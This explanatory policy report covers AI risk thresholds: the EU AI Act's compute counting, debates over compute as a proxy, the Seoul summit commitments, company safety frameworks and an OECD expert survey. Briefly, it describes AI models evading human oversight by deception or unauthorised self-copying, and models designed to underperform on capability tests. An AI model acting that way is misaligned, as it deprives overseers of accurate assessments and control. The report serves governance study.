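Recital 111 of the AI Act suggests counting all computation meant to improve a model before its release. This includes pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards on selected examples) and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). For a model near the threshold, which computation is counted can determine whether it falls above or below.

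Suppose a model with 150 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Suppose also that the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generated 2 trillion of the tokens. Generating text takes only the two prediction operations per parameter, so those tokens took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate.

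| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning at 1% | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning at 14% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Other companies often fine-tune a released model many times, and recounting compute for every version would be a heavy burden for little gain in accuracy. Erben and colleagues prefer to count, by default, all compute that contributes directly to the final parameters, with specific exceptions. They note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model after pre-training, so the share left out by counting only pre-training may no longer be small.

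Neither rule captures how much fine-tuning and similar methods improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements, which use little compute, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They propose setting the threshold with finished products such as ChatGPT in mind and testing models with the enhancements in place.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", can change the count far more. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes only 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model and its training compute is also counted, the total is almost 400 times higher and well over the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the count for a distilled version of a large model to take the original's compute into account,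 according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers had no such guidance when Hooker was writing a year earlier.

### Heim and Koessler's argument for a first filter

Training a language model with more compute tends to make it better at predicting text, which tends to make it more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails where people depend on it. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

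They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are cheap or easy to reverse. Compute therefore serves only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues also describe, and a developer can drop its early precautions if tests show that its model is harmless. Regulators in other fields work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does.

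Heim and Koessler also compared compute with other measures. Capability tests are more closely related to risk, but small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and a company could design a model to do badly on them. "Effective compute", which adjusts compute for improvements in training methods, has no agreed definition. Before training, these measures can only be forecast, and the forecasts are unreliable.

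The argument is strongest for harmless models above the threshold, since wrongly including them leads only to some paperwork and testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because the filter gives officials no reason to look at it. The EU can designate smaller models, which partly solves this problem, but officials must first notice the model by other means.

Heim and Koessler found both the American order and the AI Act largely in line with their proposal. Their main reservation was that the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks could be read to mean that compute determines which safeguards a developer needs. They wanted the Act's codes of practice to tie those safeguards to test results.

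### Hooker's case against compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a July 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard of language models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She credits better data, distillation and training on human feedback.

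These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look. They count parameters, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a small model may have used a lot of compute. They also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but not that compute is a poor guide to which of a given year's models is the most capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

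Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer, because although researchers can forecast from compute how well a model will predict text, many specific abilities improve erratically, and some studies rest on fewer than 100 models. So nobody could show that danger begins at 10^25 rather than 10^24. Heim and Koessler's filter doesn't depend on knowing where danger begins, but a government that attached heavy duties to the threshold would need to know.

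She also lists things that the count misses. Two models with equal compute get the same rating even if only one has had safety training. Search tools or more computation on each answer can greatly improve a model after training, but neither is counted. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every compute threshold it reviewed still left out computation after training. Some harms also occur far below both thresholds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, and this trend appears among models too small for either government's threshold to cover.

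Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. She cites as a precedent the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar recommendations to policymakers. Such a rule would always give regulators some models to examine. Hooker doesn't address one drawback, which is that a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would fall in the top group, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

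In a revised version of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role they gave compute. They cited her to support their own statement that compute is a very crude proxy. Both sides reject compute as the sole measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models to examine first.

### How a legal proxy drifts from its purpose

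Lawmakers often regulate something measurable in place of what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes cases in which this went wrong. In 1992 the US Congress imposed royalties on home digital music recording equipment because it expected digital tape recorders to become ubiquitous. The law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A court later held that the law didn't cover an MP3 player that copied music from a hard drive, and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

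A proxy can also fail because someone works around it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty didn't forbid.

Compute thresholds are vulnerable to both problems. Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and better methods then halve the requirement. The next model with that ability needs only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the rules. A developer that wanted to avoid them could stop training just short of the threshold or move work to a stage that the rules leave out. Hooker relates this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

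Cheaper chips, by contrast, mean that more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold with models that are no more dangerous than before. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have dealt with this by covering only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At Clark's prices the two tests covered nearly the same models, but as prices fell the cost test would have exempted larger and larger models.

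Whether a compute threshold should go up or down over time depends on its purpose. Regulators would have to lower it as training methods improve if they wanted to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but raise it as developers use more compute if they wanted to catch only the leading models. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as aiming to catch the leading models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

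The Commission must amend the figure when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed it to set a higher one. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26. But the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, which the Commission reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has the original 10^25.

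## May 2024: the Seoul summit's promise to identify shared risk thresholds

A compute threshold helps a government choose which models to examine, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made plans to identify the point at which the risks of advanced AI become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, nine months later.

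### From Bletchley to Seoul

Companies had begun setting thresholds before governments discussed them together. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) described a similar practice, in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't in place.

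In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the EU and 28 countries, including China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They set no risk thresholds. Each country would develop its own risk-based rules, and the signatories accepted that "our approaches may differ".

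On the summit's second day, ten of the countries and the EU met leading AI companies to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this smaller group.

### What the ministers agreed

The UK and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit produced several texts with similar names. The leaders' declaration and the statement of intent on safety science are both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The promise on thresholds is in a separate text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

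At the Seoul summit, ministers acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They planned to do this with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris.

The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The examples did not include cyberattacks, a particular worry at Bletchley. The ministers also suggested that an assessment could consider a model's safeguards, its likely uses and misuses, and how many people it reaches, as well as its capabilities.

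The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' wording is looser. They did not commit every country to using the same thresholds or specify what a government should do when a model crosses one. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories.

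### What the companies promised

The day before, 16 companies had agreed to set their own thresholds. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. The Chinese government made no promise about thresholds at the summit.

According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each also promised to:

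- assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it chose them;
- monitor how close its models come to those thresholds;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if no safeguards could do so.

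A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The only condition was that someone should be able to assess whether a model had crossed them.

| | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 27 countries and the EU | 16 companies at first |
| What the threshold marks | The point where risk would be severe without safeguards | The point where severe risk is intolerable unless safeguards reduce it |
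| What happens above it | Not specified | The company adds safeguards, or does not develop or deploy the model |
| Due by the Paris summit | Proposals for discussion | A published safety framework |

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on the thresholds "where risks become severe". In principle the two fit together, since governments would mark where safeguards become necessary and each company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

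The governments' and companies' thresholds were due before the same summit, so the companies had to write theirs without the governments' proposals to build on. Neither text covers what happens if a company's threshold is laxer than the governments', or if two companies set different limits for the same danger. The companies agreed to take input from their home governments "as appropriate", but other countries where people would use the models had no definite role. Each company would also judge for itself whether the remaining risk was low enough, although it had a commercial interest in the answer.

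Under one clause, the companies' thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. This could have connected the companies' efforts with the governments', but only if governments had agreed on something more specific than the Seoul statement.

### What became of the companies' promise

The companies' record was mixed at first. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker covering the 16 companies. After the February 2025 deadline, the tracker showed that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

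Four more companies later joined. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve based their frameworks on capability thresholds. They committed to testing whether models were approaching these thresholds, protecting the weights of more dangerous models from theft, limiting misuse, and halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published a framework at that point, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

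Few of the companies stated their limits mainly as a probability of harm. In its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the familiar reason that capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk. The Forum accepts that capability thresholds can miss how people use a system after release, which also affects the harm it does.

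Companies can also change their frameworks easily. The Seoul commitments let them do so as long as they explain why in public, and METR's list shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to 2026. A revision can tighten a threshold as well as loosen it, but a threshold constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that company frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes the decision.

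### What became of the governments' promise

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, urged governments to keep the promise they had made in Seoul. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* proposed that they adopt interim thresholds immediately and improve them over time. It suggested an upper limit on training compute, along with thresholds for a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, to self-replicate, and to alter and improve its own code. Under the proposal, experts would later quantify these thresholds where possible, and each summit would revise them. Every participating country would also create a national regulator by the end of 2025 to apply the resulting standards.

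The governments did not take up the idea in their joint statement at the Paris summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In the version that the Council of the European Union sent out for adoption, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but do not mention thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, The Tribune reported, although the UK had co-chaired the Seoul summit, where ministers made their promise. An analysis on the trade and development platform eTrade for all welcomed the Paris summit as a turn from AI safety towards innovation and the public good.

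Experts discussed thresholds at a session in Paris organised by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, which had already surveyed experts on the subject. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. They saw some agreement in practice, since developers often set capability thresholds for the same three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. Some warned that this could be groupthink. According to the OECD's account, the session left open how to measure each type of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one, among other questions. Governments would have needed to answer both before they could make the proposals they had planned at Seoul.

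The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which NewsX (2026) printed in full, does not mention thresholds. On safety, it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), companies made new commitments there to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed many risks, including loss of control, in the corridors but had left them out of the official outcome.

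The New Delhi text attracted far more support than the Seoul statement. It had 88 endorsers at first, including the United States and China, and 91 by the later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. It requires little of endorsers on risk, which probably made it easier to endorse.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's priorities as prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI.

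### Two ways to use a risk threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published their paper on risk thresholds in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. It considers how a risk threshold, once set, should affect decisions about a model, a practical question the ministers had left open.

A developer can apply a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk and comparing the estimate with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. The developer goes ahead with development or deployment only when the estimate falls below the threshold.

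The indirect way is to use the risk threshold beforehand to set a capability threshold, as in the earlier example of the ten groups of attackers. The developer then only has to test each new model's capabilities, without estimating the probability of a disaster again.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but they favour using them indirectly for now because risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They think risk thresholds should be used more directly if estimates become more reliable. They also encourage regulators to work on risk thresholds, since regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

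The indirect way also suits international work better, because a government can repeat a capability test more easily than it can check a company's estimate of how criminals will behave. The uncertainty remains, however, because a developer that misjudges how capability leads to harm will set the capability threshold in the wrong place, and every later test will rely on that threshold. Several participants at the Paris session raised this difficulty of translating between risk and capability.

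### How aviation and nuclear regulators set limits

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours looks almost impossible to check. A single aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Regulators arrived at the figure by working backwards from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. This suggested a limit of one in ten million for all such failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them:

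10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight-hour for each type of failure

Manufacturers show by calculation that they meet the limit. Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The expected rate of loss is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10 per hour, a tenth of the limit. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Two AI safeguards often aren't independent, because a trick that gets past one may also get past the other.

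British nuclear regulators require operators whose risk falls between their two limits to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". If a safeguard would prevent an expected $1 million of harm a year, the operator would have to pay for it if it cost $1 million a year, and probably if it cost $2 million, but not if it cost $1 billion. The point at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement.

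Applied to AI, this principle would require more than the Seoul commitments do. The companies promised to keep risks below their thresholds, so a company could stop improving its safeguards once its risks were just below the thresholds. Under the nuclear rule, it would have to continue as long as further improvements were worth the cost.

### A worked example

Suppose criminals attempt 20 major cyberattacks a year on power companies, each of which would cause at least $100 million of damage if it succeeded. Help from a new AI model would raise their success rate from 1% to 1.5%. These numbers are invented.

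- Without the model: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 successful attacks a year
- With the model: 20 × 0.015 = 0.3 successful attacks a year
- Added by the model: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years

Suppose also that the government will accept at most 0.01 additional successful attacks a year, which is one per century. The model is ten times over the limit, so its safeguards must cut the added risk to a tenth before the developer may release it. The attackers' success rate could then rise to at most 1.05%, since 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01.

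This applies a risk threshold directly, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. In the table, the limit stays at 0.01 while the other numbers vary.

| Attempts a year, before and after release | Success rate, before and after release | Added successful attacks a year | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, unchanged | 1% to 1.5% | 0.1 | 10-fold |
| 20, unchanged | 1% to 1.1% | 0.02 | 2-fold |
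| 5, unchanged | 1% to 1.1% | 0.005 | None |
| 20, rising to 30 | 1% to 1.5% | 0.25 | 25-fold |
| 20, unchanged | 1% to 3% | 0.4 | 40-fold |

Nobody can yet estimate most of these inputs well. The number of attempted attacks is uncertain because companies often don't notice or report the ones that fail. That number may also rise if the model enables people to carry out attacks they couldn't manage before, and testing the model alone can't show how many such people there are.

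The change in the success rate is easier to study. Researchers can ask one group of people to carry out simulated attacks with the model and another group without it. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 7,700 simulated attacks in each group. They can run smaller studies on easier tasks, but they must then guess how the results carry over to real attacks.

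The effect of safeguards is uncertain too. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of requests for help with an attack. If each attacker asks once, 10% get help and the added risk falls to 0.01, just within the limit. If each attacker asks ten times, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, about 65% get help and the added risk is 0.065, more than six times the limit.

A limit for each model also doesn't account for how many models there are. If ten developers each released one that added 0.01 attacks a year, the total would be 0.1 a year, assuming the effects add up. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by dividing an overall limit among the possible failures. For AI, somebody would have to divide an overall limit among developers in different countries, which is a good reason for governments to work on thresholds together. The Seoul statement contains no method for dividing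 such a limit.

### Setting limits without accident records

Aviation regulators began with a known accident rate, which AI lacks. The reply at the Paris session was that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss its limits, and history gives this some support. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated how often reactors would suffer severe accidents, when the industry had few accidents to count. It listed the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and combined the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Three years later, an expert review found the method useful but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. So regulators can begin before accidents happen, although they should not put much trust in the first figures.

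The comparison is weaker for AI misuse. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, including from other industries. Cyberattackers look for ways around safeguards and change methods when a safeguard stops them, so there is no comparable failure rate to enter into the calculation.

Governments could still set provisional limits by expert judgement. CFG points out that regulators in radiology and food safety commonly do this where experimental data are scarce, and revise the limits as evidence improves. Participants in Paris warned against applying the same standard to every area, because cybercrime is an established problem while the risks from autonomous AI are newer. Cyberattacks are also better understood, so governments might be able to use risk thresholds directly for them well before they could for a model that escapes human control.

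## July 2024 to August 2025: the OECD's consultation and expert survey on thresholds

In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the OECD began to find out what experts thought about AI risk thresholds and where they disagreed. It wanted to know which kinds of threshold people considered useful, who should set them, and what a company should have to do when its model crosses one.

### Whom the OECD asked

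OECD staff launched the project on behalf of the co-chairs of the organisation's Expert Group on AI Futures, which studies how AI may develop and what governments could do about it. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. In its announcement, the OECD said that some people found existing compute thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and that nobody could enforce the thresholds companies set for themselves.

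The OECD collected views in two ways. The first was its *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024), a web page where anyone could log in and comment. It had six open questions: which publications people had found useful, whether compute thresholds were appropriate, what other kinds of threshold would be valuable, how governments or companies could set thresholds and measure systems against them, what to require of systems above a threshold, and what else the OECD should consider.

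The other was a survey of invited experts, which Schuett and colleagues designed and analysed. They published both sets of results in August 2025, about ten months after the survey closed.

| | Public consultation | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 July to 1 October 2024 | Mid-September to mid-October 2024 |
| Open to | Anyone | 379 invited experts |
| Participants | 45 | 166 |
| Format | Six open questions | 98 statements under 13 questions |
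| Form of the results | Number of people who raised each point | Average agreement with each statement |

Of the 379 experts, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI advisers. The other 111 were outside researchers at places such as MIT, Google DeepMind and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Survey participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". An average of 1 means "somewhat agree". An average near 0 is harder to interpret, because it can occur when participants have no strong view or when agreement and disagreement balance out.

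### What people wrote in the consultation

The commenters disagreed about compute thresholds. Nineteen people saw an advantage in using compute as a stand-in for a model's capability before the model exists, and 12 liked that it is a number. But 25 objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 that better training methods quickly make any figure outdated. Twenty-six people wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, while 3 considered them sufficient alone and 4 strongly opposed them.

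These arguments closely follow the papers published that summer. When the OECD asked for useful publications, respondents most often named Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds (11 mentions), Heim and Koessler's on compute (8) and Hooker's essay (7). Heim and Hooker also took part in the consultation. The comments therefore mostly show how specialists in a small field disagreed over familiar arguments, and they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

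People suggested many other things a threshold could measure:

- 19 proposed capabilities, together with suitable safeguards.
- 14 proposed the setting in which people use a system and how many users it reaches.
- 13 proposed the probability and severity of harm, though one person objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".
- 11 proposed how far a system can act on its own.
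- 5 proposed economic impact, such as the value AI adds by automating research and development.

A threshold based on the number of users could cover a fairly weak model that hundreds of millions of people rely on, while a far more capable model still in a company's laboratory would fall below it.

For systems above a threshold, 15 people wanted continuous monitoring and testing, 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability, and 10 wanted detailed safeguards. Five suggested licensing or certification by an outside body. Only one person called for countries to harmonise their thresholds, although the consultation's last question invited any further advice.

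### What makes a good threshold

Harmonisation got more support in the survey, where experts gave an average rating of 1.14 to the statement that thresholds in different countries should, "as much as possible, be set in similar ways". But the statement was mild. A government could agree with it and still accept ten times as much risk as its neighbour, as long as both set their limits by a similar method.

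Of the 98 statements, the one with the highest average, 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Regular updating averaged 1.47 and enforcement by governments 1.46. The experts gave less support to the statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges. It averaged 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

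The experts also wanted thresholds to rest on explicit arguments (1.42), but they did not agree on what a good argument would be. For risk thresholds, the survey offered four possible bases:

| Basis for a risk threshold | Average |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion on how much risk is acceptable | 0.63 |
| Limits from other industries, adapted to AI | 0.61 |
| Weighing the harms of AI systems against their benefits | 0.59 |
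| The risks people accept in daily life, for example by driving | −0.02 |

None of these had strong support. Respondents also tended to agree (0.82) that limits from industries such as aviation and nuclear power might not apply to AI. They were more confident about capability thresholds and wanted developers to base them on threat models (1.05), which describe how a model could lead to harm.

The difference matters for international work because how much risk to accept is the part of the problem governments would have to agree on.

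### Who should set thresholds

| Who should set thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The experts rejected company control of thresholds more firmly than any other idea in the survey. They also disliked the idea of companies setting thresholds only until governments take over, which is roughly what was happening with capability thresholds at the time. On average, they were neutral about joint control. In the survey's example of it, governments set outer bounds and companies choose their own thresholds within them, which is close to the division of work planned at Seoul.

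The experts preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. A panel might limit the influence of any one interest, and conflicts of interest were among the experts' greatest concerns (1.54). But Schuett and colleagues leave the design of the panels, including how to choose members, to future work. A panel would also need a way to reach a decision when its members disagree about acceptable risk, a problem governments also face.

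The experts wanted intergovernmental organisations to give input (1.19). Support for this was lower than for input from academic institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28), but slightly higher than for input from AI companies (1.12). Input from the general public had less support (0.66), and some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. The survey did not include a statement that an intergovernmental body should set thresholds itself, so it does not show whether experts would want the OECD to do so.

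### What each kind of threshold should do

Most respondents supported having capability thresholds (average score 1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). Compute thresholds were the exception, with an average of 0.28. Answers on compute varied more than on any other statement, so the low average reflects disagreement among respondents.

The experts agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20), and gave moderate support to using it to choose systems for closer scrutiny (0.68). This position is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter.

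The answers on timing fit that idea less well. The main practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, but the experts gave checking thresholds before training an average rating of only 0.46. They much preferred checks before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30).

The experts differed from Koessler and colleagues, who recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The experts gave that use an average rating of 0.56, compared with 1.22 for using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions. Part of the gap may come from the word "inform", which implies very little commitment. A company could look at a risk estimate, release the model anyway and still claim that the estimate had informed its decision.

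Wording probably also explains an odd result on the number of risk thresholds. The experts wanted a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which no more safeguards are needed (0.91). They also supported the British nuclear rule for the range in between (0.90). These answers describe a system with two limits, yet the statement that there should be two tiers of risk thresholds averaged 0.02. Some respondents may have taken it to exclude further tiers, or to mean that a single pair of limits should cover every kind of harm. The second reading would conflict with the experts' strong support for separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

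### What should happen above a threshold

| Kind of threshold | Notify the government | Notify an independent public body | Examine or improve the system | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | 1.26 | 1.35 | Not asked | Pause development and deployment: 1.27 |
| Capability threshold | 1.04 | 1.16 | Add safeguards: 1.23 | Pause if the company can't provide adequate safeguards: 0.83 |
| Risk threshold | Not asked | Not asked | Examine further before deployment: 1.49 | Avoid a strict rule: 0.00 |
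| Compute threshold | 0.65 | 0.79 | Assess the risks further: 0.97 | Not asked |

The statement on a strict rule was that, because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable, a risk threshold should not be part of a rule such as "if an AI system exceeds a risk threshold, it may not be deployed". Its average of 0.00 means that support and opposition balanced out. The experts were probably more divided than indifferent, since the statement was not among the five with the most neutral answers.

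The statement also combines a reason with a conclusion. Someone who trusted the estimates but opposed strict rules because such rules might block useful products would have had no obvious way to answer.

Experts who hesitated to stop a deployment because of a risk estimate were much more willing to stop one if a model crossed a red line. The definition of a red line explains part of this difference, but red lines are also easier to check. A tester can observe a model copying itself to another computer, whereas a company has to calculate the probability of a disaster and can choose assumptions that keep the result below the limit. The experts were worried about this, rating the statement that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold 1.44 on average.

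Outside checking could make a strict rule more credible. The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for verifying whether a system has crossed a threshold. An outside auditor would still need a reliable way to estimate risk, which the experts thought was lacking (1.23).

Respondents also agreed that it remains unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). A capability threshold can therefore specify when a company should act without establishing how much it must do.

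### Where businesses differed

Schuett and colleagues compared people from the private sector with everyone else and reported the five largest differences.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to choose systems for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for models whose weights are widely available | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
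| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Respondents from business leaned slightly against using compute thresholds as an initial filter, the use that Heim and Koessler consider most defensible. Commercial interest could explain this, since a compute threshold brings scrutiny before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. But these respondents were also less worried about the limits of model evaluations, which is consistent with their view on compute, because someone who trusts capability tests has less need for a cruder filter.

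The differences are uncertain because few people from business took part. They made up 21.6% of those who gave their sector, or about 25 people. The averages may be based on even fewer, since all five private-sector figures are exact twelfths (−0.167, for example, is −2/12), which suggests a group of 12 or 24. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the average by a third of a point. Comparing two groups on 98 statements will also produce some large differences by chance.

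At least one trade association, ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology companies, wrote to the OECD. *Comments of ACT*, by Scarpelli and Sankararaman, supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and refers the OECD to the association's own AI principles and a framework for healthcare AI, but takes no position on compute or any other threshold. The association's members are unlikely to train models anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, so it had less reason than a large developer to argue about that figure.

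### How much weight the survey can bear

The sample is weighted towards people who have chosen to advise an intergovernmental organisation, because about 71% of the invitations went to the OECD's own network. These people may be keener than AI experts in general on harmonised thresholds and on a role for bodies like the OECD.

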